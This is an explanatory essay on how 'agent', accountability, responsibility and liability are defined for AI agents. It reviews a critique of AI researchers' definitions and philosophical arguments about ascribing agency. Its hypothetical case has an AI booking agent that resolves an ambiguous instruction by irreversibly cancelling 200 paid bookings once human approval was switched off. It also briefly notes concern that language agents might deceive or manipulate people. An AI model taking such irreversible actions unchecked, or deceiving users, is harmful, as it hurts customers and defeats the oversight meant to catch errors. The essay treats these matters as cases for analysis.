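# Accountability in definitions of AI agents, and the problem of many hands

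## Agents, accountability, responsibility and liability

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a company database or a payment service. Most AI agents today run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of writing. AI researchers usually define an agent by its ability to perceive its surroundings, pursue goals and act without someone directing each step. Some sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers think this definition is incomplete or even incoherent because it leaves out accountability. In their view, when people call someone an agent, they also treat that person as having to answer for their actions.

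When an AI agent does harm, one company may have trained the model, another built the agent, a third deployed it and a person typed the instruction. With so many contributors, it can be hard to say who should answer for the harm. Writers from different fields who discuss this problem use the words "agent", "accountability", "responsibility" and "liability" differently enough to misunderstand one another.

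### Three meanings of "agent"

In AI research, "agent" is a technical term with fairly undemanding criteria. In the standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that computer agents are expected to operate autonomously, perceive their environment, persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a loop in which a function maps what the system perceives to an action, the action changes the environment, and the changed environment supplies new perceptions. The developer or the user provides an objective, which determines which results count as success.

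Philosophers usually use "agent" to mean a being that acts for reasons. What that requires is contested, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* singles out John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account as especially influential. They ask whether the process that produced an action belongs to the person and would have responded to good reasons for acting otherwise. Someone under hypnosis fails this test because even an excellent reason to stop would not have stopped him. Fischer and Ravizza also require some of those reasons to be moral, which demands much more than pursuing a goal. The meaning of "autonomy" also varies by field. In philosophy it can mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives. In computer science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out, it tends to mean doing complex tasks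 for long periods without a human in the loop.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and can bind that principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American common law on the subject, both must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Much of this law deals with what an agent may do when instructions are incomplete. In an example from Riedl and Desai, you tell your agent to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100 but don't name a courier. The agent may choose one, because an agent's authority includes whatever he or she "reasonably understands" the task to need. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded that authority and, if so, owes the extra $50 personally. A computer program can currently be neither principal nor agent at common law, according to a Restatement comment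 cited in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025).

The sentence "The agent cancelled the hotel on Maria's behalf" can mean different things to a software engineer, a philosopher and a lawyer. The engineer takes it to mean that a program sent a cancellation command in response to a request Maria typed. The philosopher may take it to mean that something considered the reasons for cancelling and acted on them. The lawyer takes it to mean that Maria had given someone authority, and that the hotel may now let the room to somebody else. The engineer's reading can be true while the other two are false. A reader who moves from the first reading to the others assumes, without noticing, that the program has a mind and that Maria has a legal representative.

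People sometimes slide from the software sense of "agent" to the legal and social one. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) quote a call to "take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense" for software. They resist it, and use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. The phrase "artificial moral agent" is similarly ambiguous among ethicists. Some mean a machine with rights and responsibilities, while others, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), borrow "agent" from software engineering, so that questions of responsibility and rights never come up.

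### Accountability

Accountability began as bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to give a count of what they owned, and his officials listed it in the Domesday Books. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, notes that the relationship has since reversed, and the authorities now account to citizens. Bovens was writing about officials of the European Union, but *No One to Blame* (2026) starts from his definition of accountability in discussing AI agents.

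Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, an employer, a parliament or a journalist. For example, a restaurant owner whose customers fell ill has to tell the health inspector how the kitchen stored its chicken. The inspector asks why the fridge log stops on Tuesday, decides whether the answer is good enough, and can close the kitchen if it isn't.

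Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the power to impose consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because without that power the person giving an account is only passing on information, but he requires only that consequences be possible. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen, the officials who look into complaints against public bodies, cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress. Consequences can also be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism, appeared before two courts, but Bovens also counts the damage that publicity did to her career as a consequence.

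The definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for accountability. A company that publishes test results for its AI model is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular forum can question the results and act on the answer. Giving orders and setting budgets are forms of control, but they work in advance and don't require anyone to justify anything.

For any accountability arrangement, Bovens asks to whom the actor owes the account (the forum), who the actor is, what conduct the account covers, and why the actor has to give it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adapt these questions to machine learning, asking who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The last question differs slightly between the two. Bovens asks about the source of the obligation, such as a hierarchy, a contract or a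 voluntary promise, while Cooper and colleagues ask what exactly the actor owes the forum.

It can be harder than it looks to say who is accountable, for what, and to whom. "Who" may be a corporate officer who had no direct part in the harm but has the money, rank or knowledge to answer for it. "For what" covers injury and lost property, but also harms that courts do not always recognise, such as privacy violations. "To whom" causes the most confusion. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives the example of the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The Bank's defenders and critics disagree about whether it is accountable, but both are right because they mean accountability to different groups.

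Many writers use "accountability" more loosely. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a praiseworthy quality in an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism. The second concept is more useful when something has gone wrong, because one can check whether a mechanism exists.

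Answerability, one part of the accountability mechanism, is the obligation to give reasons when asked. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), someone first asks the person in charge for an answer, and that person remains open to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

### Moral responsibility

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require that the person's conduct helped to cause the outcome, that they knew or could have known what might follow, and that they acted freely.

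The American philosopher Joel Feinberg analysed blame more simply, as causation plus fault. We blame people for harm that they caused by acting badly or carelessly. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry adds his further requirement that the fault made that sort of harm likely. A chemist who leaves poison on a shelf in an unlabelled bottle is at fault. If the bottle falls and cuts a colleague's foot, the chemist helped cause the injury but does not meet Feinberg's further requirement for blame, because the carelessness made poisoning likely, not cuts.

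Gary Watson, another American philosopher, divided responsibility into attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to me if it comes from my values and so shows something about who I am. I am accountable for it, in Watson's sense, if other people may fairly demand better of me and treat me worse for falling short. A cruel act may be fully attributable to someone who grew up in squalor and violence, but it may still be unfair to blame him as we would blame someone who had an easier start. Some philosophers do not accept that these are two kinds of responsibility.

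Papers on AI cite both Watson and Bovens on "accountability", but the two use the word for different ideas. Watson asks whether the demand is fair, while Bovens asks whether anyone is in a position to make it and to act on the reply. A warlord in a country without courts can be accountable in Watson's sense but not in Bovens's. The ideas overlap in one place, because Watson also calls responsibility "a triadic relationship" (quoted in *Holding others responsible*), in which someone is responsible to others for something. Cooper and colleagues use this overlap to join the two theories. They argue that being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, and that having suffered it is almost always enough to earn a place in the forum. That seems right about who ought to be in the relationship, but it does not create the relationship where none exists.

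### Liability

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or undergo punishment. In much of the law it depends on fault, as in negligence, where the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay even without having intended harm or been careless, as Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* explains. James Goudkamp, a scholar of tort law, says lawyers widely treat defamation and the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* as strict liability torts. In *Rylands*, a nineteenth-century English case, a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through into a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay, though he had not been careless himself.

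Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else did. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's negligence at work, where the employee is at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* mentions parents who are liable for what their young children do, and American sailors who all lose shore leave because a few shipmates misbehaved. Blame does not transfer in this way. Hannah Arendt, replying to Feinberg in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), agreed with him that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt".

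A surgeon who operates drunk will meet accountability, blame and liability all at once, which is perhaps why people run them together. Each can also turn up alone:

- A minister explains to parliament a clerk's mistake that she could not have prevented. She owes the account and may lose her job over it, but she is not to blame and owes nobody damages.
- A man promises his dying brother that he will keep his letters, then burns them. He has done wrong, but no law covers it and nobody alive knows enough to ask him why.
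- An airline pays a fixed sum for every late suitcase. It is liable even if its staff did everything properly, and the passenger gets the money without anyone explaining anything.

Some philosophers would object to the first example because they hold, in a view Lechterman traces to Watson, that nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, disagrees. She holds that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done, which is closer to Bovens's usage. She also advises distinguishing accountability from the duty to compensate. The suitcase example shows why, since a payment can settle the claim without anyone learning what went wrong.

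### A hypothetical case: the booking agent

In a hypothetical case, a travel company uses an AI agent to manage its hotel bookings. A developer trained the underlying language model. A second firm, the integrator, built the agent on that model and connected it to a payment provider's tool, which reports whether a customer has paid. The travel company is the deployer because it put the agent to work, and the employee who instructs it is the user.

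One Thursday evening the employee types "Clear out the dead bookings before the weekend" and goes home. She means abandoned drafts and expired quotes, which the agent deletes. It also finds 200 bookings that the payment tool lists as "pending", classes them as unpaid, and cancels them overnight. All 200 are valid, because the customers had paid by bank transfer and the money was on its way. By the time anyone at the company notices, the hotels have resold 60 of the rooms.

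The developer had never heard of the travel company, but it knew from its tests that the model sometimes acts on an ambiguous instruction when it should ask what the user means. It mentioned this in its documentation and recommended human approval before any step that is hard to undo.

The integrator had read that advice and built an approval screen for cancellations, which customers could switch off. The integrator had tested the agent only with card payments.

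The payment provider had explained in its technical notes that a bank transfer can show as "pending" for three working days, but it did not know that anyone's software was using the label to decide what to cancel.

At the travel company, the operations manager had switched off the approval screen in the spring because staff found it slow. He knew this would let the agent cancel bookings unchecked. The finance department had started accepting bank transfers two weeks before that Thursday without telling him or the integrator.

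The employee had typed the same instruction a month earlier, and only drafts and old quotes had disappeared. She believed the approval screen was still on.

The agent's log lists every step it took, including 200 cancellations, each with a sentence generated by the model that gives non-payment as the reason. The customers had received confirmations by email and did not know that software handled their bookings. They learned of the cancellations from an automatic email at four in the morning.

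## How AI research defines an agent, and what it leaves out

The booking agent counts as an agent by the usual standards of AI research because it read the list of bookings, worked out which ones to cancel and cancelled them overnight with nobody watching. Under those standards, it doesn't matter whether anyone could hold it accountable for the 200 cancellations. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) examines how AI researchers have defined agents since the mid-1990s and finds accountability almost entirely missing from the early definitions. Timaite and Castelle, of the University of Warwick, draw on sociology and on linguistic anthropology, which studies how people use language in social life.

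They began by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "language agent" and reading the most cited results. They traced each publication's definition back to its sources and looked at later papers that cited the publication, which gave them an idea of the definition's influence. They then picked a few that they considered exemplary, including some from neighbouring fields such as robotics.

The evaluative grid used to compare the definitions is adapted from Marres and colleagues (2024). Its elements of agency come from Enfield and Kockelman, who treat agency as made up of separable parts. Enfield (2007), commenting on an article by Kockelman, drew a parallel with the subject of a sentence. Linguists had found that "subject" is a cluster of properties, and that some languages spread those properties over different parts of a clause. If agency is also a cluster, one can check which of its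 properties any definition of an agent includes.

### The elements of agency

The grid has two groups of elements, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to determine one's actions and their results. It consists of control, composition and anticipation. *Disrupting Agents, Distributing Agency* (Zuckerman, 2017) describes men in the Lao town of Luang Prabang gambling on pétanque, a game like bowls. Their games illustrate all three elements of flexibility.

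Control is the ability to determine whether a visible behaviour occurs. A pétanque player controls when he throws, but not whether he flinches. When a spectator, Can, walked onto the court and screamed just as a player, Bii, was taking his shot, everyone there agreed that this had made Bii flinch and miss.

Composition is the capacity to design one's behaviour to accomplish something. In another game, a player called Taa had to consider the scoring when choosing his target, because knocking out the jack (the small ball) would have earned him fewer points than knocking out the ball he aimed at.

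Anticipation, which Enfield also calls "subprehension", is the capacity to foresee how other people will react. Can used it when he timed his scream, expecting the noise to put Bii off.

In the grid, accountability concerns what other people think of someone's behaviour and what they do about it. Its elements are evaluation, entitlement and obligation. Evaluation means that others praise or blame the behaviour and can demand reasons for it. Bii glared at Can and shouted "You!", and the two of them traded threats while the audience laughed. Zuckerman later watched his film of the game several times and could not see Bii flinch. The only evidence that the scream had worked was how Bii and the spectators reacted. Can may well have caused the miss, but he was answerable for it that afternoon because other people treated him as the cause.

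Entitlement is a right to do something and to give reasons for doing it. *Social Agency and Grammar* (Rossi and Zinken, 2017) analyses a conversation in an Italian kitchen where Sergio is dyeing Greta's hair and some of the dye runs down her forehead. Sergio remarks that it needs wiping off. A friend, Dino, offers to do it, but Greta wipes it off first, and she hardly has to explain why because it is her own forehead.

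Obligation is a duty to do something and to give reasons for it. In another of Rossi and Zinken's recordings, Michele and Remo are looking for something to pour tea with, and Michele finds a soup ladle in a dirty pot. Remo says it would be necessary to wash it, and walks off towards the door. Michele asks whether Remo would like to do it. Remo replies that he has something to do, and Michele is left to wash it. Neither man had particular responsibility for the ladle, but once the question came up, Remo needed an excuse for not washing it.

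This idea of accountability is broader than Bovens's. It covers rights as well as duties, and even a glare across a pétanque court counts as a judgement. Timaite and Castelle themselves find it helpful to think of accountability as answerability, and they distinguish it from personal moral responsibility.

The grid also records whether a definition locates agency in an individual or distributes it over several people and things. Timaite and Castelle suggest comparing a person walking, a person driving and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car. Every element on the grid belongs to the person walking. A woman walking to work controls her steps, picks her route and can tell that the man coming towards her is about to step aside. If she knocks someone over, people blame her. She has a right to use the pavement and a duty to look where she is going.

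When she drives, her control depends partly on the car, because pressing the brake pedal stops it only if the brakes work. She also needs a licence, a formal entitlement to drive, and her duties are heavier because a car can kill people. But she still decides where the car goes, and if it hits a cyclist, people will ask her to answer for it before anyone else.

In the self-driving car she chooses the destination and very little else. A company designed the software that steers, plans the turns and predicts whether the cyclist will pull out. Most of the flexibility has moved to the car and its manufacturer, but accountability does not automatically move with it. After a crash, the police may well start with the woman in the driving seat because she is there. Rossi and Zinken, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, distinguish between whoever physically carries out an action, whoever decides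 on it and whoever is responsible for its effects. The walker is all three, but for the self-driving car they may be three different parties, and people disagree about who is responsible.

### Six definitions from the 1990s

Historians of AI often trace the idea of an agent to "Pandemonium", a 1958 paper by Oliver Selfridge, but AI researchers rarely made agents their main subject until the 1990s. Timaite and Castelle attribute this change to several developments. Researchers in "distributed AI" had begun to study intelligence as something that many programs achieve together. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was dissatisfied with robots that worked only in surroundings engineers had arranged, and wanted to build an "autonomous agent" that could cope with change. The World Wide Web had given ordinary users more information than they could handle, so researchers proposed software assistants to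 manage it.

AI researchers need a definition mainly to tell agents apart from other software. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 paper, "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?", made this distinction based on the program's relation to its environment. At the time, many AI programs were expert systems, which applied specialist knowledge to a narrow field and did not explicitly depend on an environment. Since Franklin and Graesser were trying to separate agents from programs like these, it is not very surprising that they did not mention blame.

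In a popular introduction to software agents, also from 1997, Jeffrey Bradshaw contrasted "descriptive" definitions, which list an agent's properties, with "ascriptive" ones, under which agency depends on the observer, so one person's intelligent agent may be no agent at all to someone else. Bradshaw reported that many researchers found the descriptive kind more acceptable.

Timaite and Castelle apply the grid to six definitions from the period. Three come from Pattie Maes, who worked on software agents, Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on multi-agent systems, and Tim Smithers, who worked on robots. The fourth is from the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Wooldridge and Jennings wrote the fifth in response to what they saw as growing noise around the word "agent", and the sixth is Franklin and Graesser's.

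| Definition | What makes something an agent | Flexibility | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maes (1993) | It tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment | Control, composition | None |
| Castelfranchi (1994) | Its behaviour aims at a certain state of the world | Control, composition, anticipation | Obligation |
| Russell and Norvig (1995) | It perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors | Control, composition | None |
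| Smithers (1995) | It is in a continuing interaction that "has the right dynamics" | Control, composition | None |
| Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) | Weak sense: it is autonomous, socially able, reactive and proactive. Strong sense: it has human-like mental states | Control, composition | None |
| Franklin and Graesser (1997) | It senses its environment and acts on it over time, following its own agenda | Control, composition | None |

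All six definitions include control and composition. Only Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any element of accountability, and it is also the only one that does not locate agency purely in the individual.

The researchers disagreed about what makes an agent autonomous. For Russell and Norvig, an autonomous agent uses its experience to work out how to reach a goal, and it matters little who chose the goal. Smithers had a stricter definition, in which autonomous behaviour had to originate in the system itself and keep evolving, so that an observer could not predict it. He complained that "undisciplined use" of the word had made it hard to distinguish autonomous agents from merely self-regulating ones. Settling this dispute would not establish whether anybody can hold the system to account.

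Castelfranchi's definition differs because he was considering worlds with several agents. He called autonomy "an intrinsically social notion" because it depends on an agent's relations with other agents as well as with its surroundings. Such an agent has to foresee what the others will do, which Castelfranchi later discussed as "mind-reading", so his definition covers anticipation on the grid. He also held that if one agent's actions happen to help another, there is an expectation that the favour will be returned. Suppose a delivery robot clears a blocked corridor and a second robot then uses it. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, the second robot perceives an open corridor and goes through. Under Castelfranchi's, it may also owe the first robot something, which is a minimal form of obligation. Evaluation and entitlement stay blank because nobody in the example blames the second robot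 or asks it for reasons.

Six definitions are too few to show what AI researchers in general thought. Timaite and Castelle chose them by judgement, and other researchers might have chosen differently. They also did the coding themselves, report no check by an independent coder, and already favoured accountability when they started.

Some of the coding is debatable. A thermostat perceives its environment and acts on it, so it satisfies Russell and Norvig's one-sentence definition without designing its behaviour to accomplish anything. Their definition was presumably coded for composition because they write elsewhere about rational agents choosing actions to reach a goal. Castelfranchi's coding also relies on his wider discussion, since his one-sentence definition contains nothing about favours. A coder who read Wooldridge and Jennings as generously might have decided that "social ability",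 or a human-like mind, involves some anticipation.

The choice of criteria also affects how well a definition does. Enfield (2017), in *Distributed Agency*, lists intentionality and causality among the key elements of agency, alongside flexibility and accountability. Had Timaite and Castelle included intentionality, Wooldridge and Jennings's strong agents would have done well on it. Timaite and Castelle left it out deliberately because they think philosophers who define agency by intentions treat it as the property of an individual, an assumption they reject.

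None of this weakens the result on accountability much, because the definitions plainly don't mention praise, blame, rights or duties, and a coder would be unlikely to find any. Timaite and Castelle also claim that the omission makes the definitions incoherent. That needs a separate argument, because a definition can leave something out and still be coherent.

### From agents to "agenticness"

Once language models became capable, researchers began to treat agency as a matter of degree. In an early paper on "language agents", Kenton and colleagues (2021) discussed systems that could only produce text and could not act directly on the world. They worried that such systems might deceive or manipulate people, and traced the danger to the gap between what designers intend and what they build. That placed accountability on the designers. Timaite and Castelle approve of this but complain that the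 paper leaves unclear what makes the language model an agent.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues (2023) avoided defining agency directly. They wrote about "increasing agency", which depends on a mix of observable and unobservable properties that a system can have to varying degrees. That same year, in a white paper for OpenAI, Shavit and colleagues replaced the word with "agenticness" and described it as a potentially helpful property. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind similarly described agency as a feature that could make AI assistants more useful.

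A scale is more practical than a yes-or-no definition because people worried about harm can track systems as they move up it, without waiting for agreement on where agency begins. But a system may move up the scale for reasons that have little to do with the model. Morris and colleagues (2024) and Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tie their levels to how much control a human keeps over the system. On such a scale, the travel company's booking agent became more autonomous in the spring, when the operations manager switched off the approval screen. The model stayed the same, and nobody had decided who would answer for the cancellations that staff no longer approved.

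These scales do at least bring in a second party, the human in control, even if control is not the same as accountability.

Recent work on agentic AI still relies on older definitions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on how to govern agentic AI and found that many, including work by Chan and colleagues, relied on Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy. It also found a second approach, which treats an AI system as the agent of a particular principal. This is closer to the legal meaning of "agent", and it at least raises the question of whom the agent is acting for.

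### Definitions in use in 2025 and 2026

Raji and Bashir's own definition is also based on pursuing goals. They define agentic AI as an autonomous system that can perceive a task, learn from and adapt to its environment, and carry out the task to reach a goal "with little or no human oversight". The definition includes control, since the system acts by itself, and composition, since they explain that it breaks a large goal into manageable steps. In their travel-planning example, a generative model can suggest an itinerary, while an agentic one also makes the bookings and checks that they don't clash with anything else in the diary. None of this requires the system to foresee how a person will react, so anticipation is missing, as is every element of accountability. The definition mentions other people only to say that they exercise little or no oversight. An overseer is often the person best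 placed to question a system's operator, so by this definition a system can look more agentic when fewer people are around to question its operator.

Singapore released a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which Raji and Bashir believe to be the only formal one devoted to the subject. The framework acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, but says that agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, "to achieve a user-defined goal". This definition includes control, because agents act independently, and composition, because they plan. Its examples of action are searching the web and creating files, neither of which requires anticipation. It does not mention evaluation, entitlement or obligation.

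The phrase "user-defined" in Singapore's definition does, however, divide the work between two parties, since the user has the goal and the software acts on it. People divide work in the same way when they ask each other for help. Enfield (2014), in *Human agency and the infrastructure for requests*, studied video recordings of such requests in Laos and identified several ways that getting a person to do something differs from using a tool. Two people are accountable to each other, so either may have to give reasons. The person asked may also refuse, or do the job differently from how it was requested. Singapore's definition includes the division of labour but leaves out the reasons that people would owe each other.

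A regulator may have good reasons to leave accountability out of its definition of an agent. The definition in a governance framework identifies the systems the framework covers, and the framework can set out companies' duties separately. If software counted as an agent only when somebody held it accountable, a company could argue that the rules for agents did not apply to its software because nobody held that software accountable.

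The fullest recent definition comes from a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a different extent:

1. representing its environment, its own state and the things it could do;
2. having goals and directing its resources towards them;
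3. assigning expected values to the available behaviours;
4. selecting a behaviour and starting it;
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring itself;
6. learning when results differ from expectations;
7. doing all of this more or less without outside control.

The threshold for having a profile is deliberately low. A sponge larva has a modest profile because it can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has one. A grain of sand in a current may follow the same path as the larva, but it has no profile because nothing in the grain directs its movement towards a goal.

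On the grid, selecting and starting a behaviour is control, and planning is composition. The third capacity is close to anticipation but not identical to it, because a vacuum cleaner can predict that there will be dust under the sofa without being able to predict how the dog will react. Chai and Railton add that more sophisticated agency involves "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want, which would supply the missing ability to predict how others will react.

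Chai and Railton's more sophisticated capacities also include "self-regulation in light of norms", which is as near as any of the three current definitions comes to accountability. A generous coder might count it as obligation. An agent that regulates itself by norms could refuse to cancel a booking a customer had paid for, because cancelling would be wrong, even if it were the quickest way to clear the list. But the agent could do that even if nobody ever checked on it, criticised it or asked it why. Self-regulation, like the rest of Chai and Railton's list, is a capacity of the agent itself, whereas the obligation in Castelfranchi's definition involves someone else, the agent who did the favour and expects one back.

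## The argument that agency without accountability is incoherent

Timaite and Castelle think that whether something is an agent depends on how others treat it, so no list of capacities could define an agent. In their introduction, they call it "incoherent" to regard agency as a property of an AI model, and "nonsensical" to claim that this property is increasing.

Later in the same paper, they make the more cautious claim that the definitions of the 1990s are incoherent if accountability is fundamental to the concept of agency. The AI researchers they criticise never agreed that it is. Calling the definitions incoherent without that condition therefore requires an argument that accountability is fundamental, which the cautious claim only assumes.

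### The argument in steps

Timaite and Castelle do not number their steps, but their argument comes to something like this:

1. To call something an agent is to place it in a practice in which people judge conduct and demand reasons for it.
2. Its internal properties alone cannot place it there, because other people have to hold it to account.
3. AI researchers' definitions of an agent list only internal properties.

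*Conclusion:* those definitions do not define agency, and talk of an AI system's "increasing agency" is meaningless.

A similar argument about money is easy to accept. Calling something money means that people take it in payment. Paper and ink can't bring that about by themselves, so a definition that mentions only the note's size and watermark does not define money. Improving the watermark also doesn't make a banknote more like money. The argument works for money because almost everyone agrees about what money is for, but there is no such agreement that agents are things people hold to account.

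Premise 3 is true of most of the definitions that Timaite and Castelle examined, though they acknowledge exceptions in Castelfranchi's definition and in the recent scales based on human control. Most of the dispute is about premises 1 and 2.

### Why agency might depend on other people

Laura Ahearn, a linguistic anthropologist whom Timaite and Castelle quote, advised researchers in 2001 to stop asking how much agency people have and instead study how people in particular times and places talk about who did what. Grammar can help with this. In some languages, including Samoan, speakers mark "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" differently from "the boy" in "the boy fell", which can show whom they regard as an agent. English makes it easy to leave the agent out, as when a hotel writes "your booking has been cancelled".

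This is good evidence that people ascribe actions to one another, that is, treat or describe someone as having done something. It is weaker evidence that they hold each other to account whenever they do so, because the boy who threw the rock gets the marking whether or not anyone minds that he threw it.

The sociologists Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), on whom Timaite and Castelle rely heavily, ask how people tell agents from non-agents, and under what conditions they start treating AI systems as agents, rather than what agency "really" is. In what they call the social licensing of agency, a community grants agency to some things and withholds it from others, and not everyone is in a position to grant it. This idea is broader than the legal one of an agent who acts for a principal, because nobody has to delegate anything.

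Timaite and Castelle note that California has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars. When a company loses its permit, its cars can presumably steer and brake as well as before, but their standing has changed. This fits premise 2 well. It is less clear that the cars have lost their *agency*, since a man who loses his driving licence is no longer allowed to drive but is still an agent.

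Philosophers have also applied the idea to people. *A Social Status Conception of Agency* (2000), a Georgetown University dissertation, treats agency as a status that society confers, rather than as free will or the ability to choose authentically. On this view, oppression harms agency itself. For example, a law that stops a woman from signing contracts takes away some of her agency, however well she can understand them.

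H.L.A. Hart, a philosopher of law, offered more direct support for premise 1 in a 1949 essay. According to *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2016), Hart thought that people mainly use sentences such as "he did it" to confess, to accuse and to ascribe responsibility. Suppose we say that Smith hit a woman, then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, that she was about to attack him, or that a bully forced him. We would take back "Smith hit her", or at least qualify it, even though the blow itself was just as we first described it. Hart concluded that the sentence had ascribed liability to Smith rather than merely describing the blow, and that the new facts defeated the ascription.

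Hart borrowed the word "defeasible" for this from property law. A law student learns that a valid contract needs at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance and so on. But a contract that meets all these conditions can still fail, so she doesn't understand contracts until she also learns what can follow "unless". Hart thought the concept of a human action worked the same way, and that philosophers who looked for its necessary and sufficient conditions were wasting their time. If he was right, we can't use a list of capacities to determine when somebody has acted.

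Hart's test can be applied to the booking agent that cancelled 200 valid bookings. When the travel company's staff learn that the payment tool had labelled those bookings "pending", they may change their minds about whom to blame, but they are very unlikely to take back the statement that the agent cancelled the bookings. People seem to mean "did it" as a plain description when they talk about software, even if Hart was right about how they use it when they talk about Smith. Timaite and Castelle could take this as a sign that the software isn't really an agent, while an AI researcher could equally take it as a sign that "agent" has a good descriptive use.

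### Babies, dogs and chess programs

A baby who keeps dropping her spoon from the high chair is doing something, but nobody thinks she owes an explanation. The same is true of a dog that has learned to open the fridge. Chai and Railton would add some machines, such as their robot vacuum cleaner and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and found new moves. If these are all agents, we can call something an agent without placing it in any practice of accountability, and premise 1 is false.

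One reply is that people do hold babies and dogs to account in a small way. Parents say "not on the floor!" long before a baby can answer, which is partly how she learns to answer. Timaite and Castelle's grid counts praise and blame as a form of accountability, so a scolded dog has a little of it. But this standard is very easy to meet. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, wrote that AlphaZero had become the expert on the underlying structure of chess, which sounds like praise. If praise is enough, some AI systems have been part of the practice of accountability for years. The standard could instead require a real demand for reasons, but then the baby wouldn't be an agent.

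Timaite and Castelle should find the second option uncomfortable. They object to theories that base agency on a person's intentions, partly because theories modelled on the adult human mind risk excluding children. A theory that requires agents to give reasons on demand also risks excluding them.

A better reply is that "agent" has more than one ordinary meaning. The political theorist Sharon Krause, in *Agency*, points out that Hurricane Katrina caused great misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds it accountable. For Krause, agents are sources of activity that can respond to ideas about what ought to be, such as principles of justice or the claims of other people. The baby is not yet an agent in this sense, and the vacuum cleaner may never be. Krause's definition saves premise 1, but only for one meaning of "agent", and AI researchers may have been defining another.

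In *Ascriptivism*, the British philosopher Peter Geach (1960) found a similar difficulty with the actions of ordinary adults. He wrote that for hundreds of the things we do on purpose, it would be "absurdly solemn" to talk of imputing the act to anyone or excusing them for it. For example, a woman who puts on a blue scarf has acted, but no one is judging her. Geach thought Hart went wrong by choosing bad examples, and several later critics agreed that a man hitting a woman was a misleading case to start from.

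A defender of premise 1 can reply that the woman is still *open* to questions. If the scarf belongs to her sister, the sister can ask why she took it. On this view, an adult can be called to account for anything she does, even if nobody usually does so. This reply is plausible, but it changes the premise to the claim that an agent is something others *could* call to account, whether or not they ever do.

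### "If the agent did it"

Geach's best-known objection concerns the word "if". Suppose Hart was right that to say "the agent cancelled the bookings" is to hold the agent responsible. An operations manager who has heard only rumours says, "If the agent cancelled the bookings, the log will show it." He isn't holding the agent responsible, because he doesn't yet know whether it cancelled them. Later he learns that it did, and he concludes that the log will show it.

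His reasoning is obviously valid, which requires "the agent cancelled the bookings" to mean the same thing both times. If the words expressed an accusation only the second time, he would be equivocating, like someone who reasons from a river bank to a savings bank. So the meaning of the words can't be the act of accusing. A thought can have the same content whether or not anyone assents to it. Geach named this the Frege point, after the logician Gottlob Frege, in his 1965 paper *Assertion*.

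Geach aimed the objection at a family of theories, including the theory that calling gambling "bad" is condemning it, not describing it. He thought such theories were far too easy to invent, and made one up to show this. According to his parody, calling a man happy is not describing him but "macarizing" him (an old word for calling someone happy).

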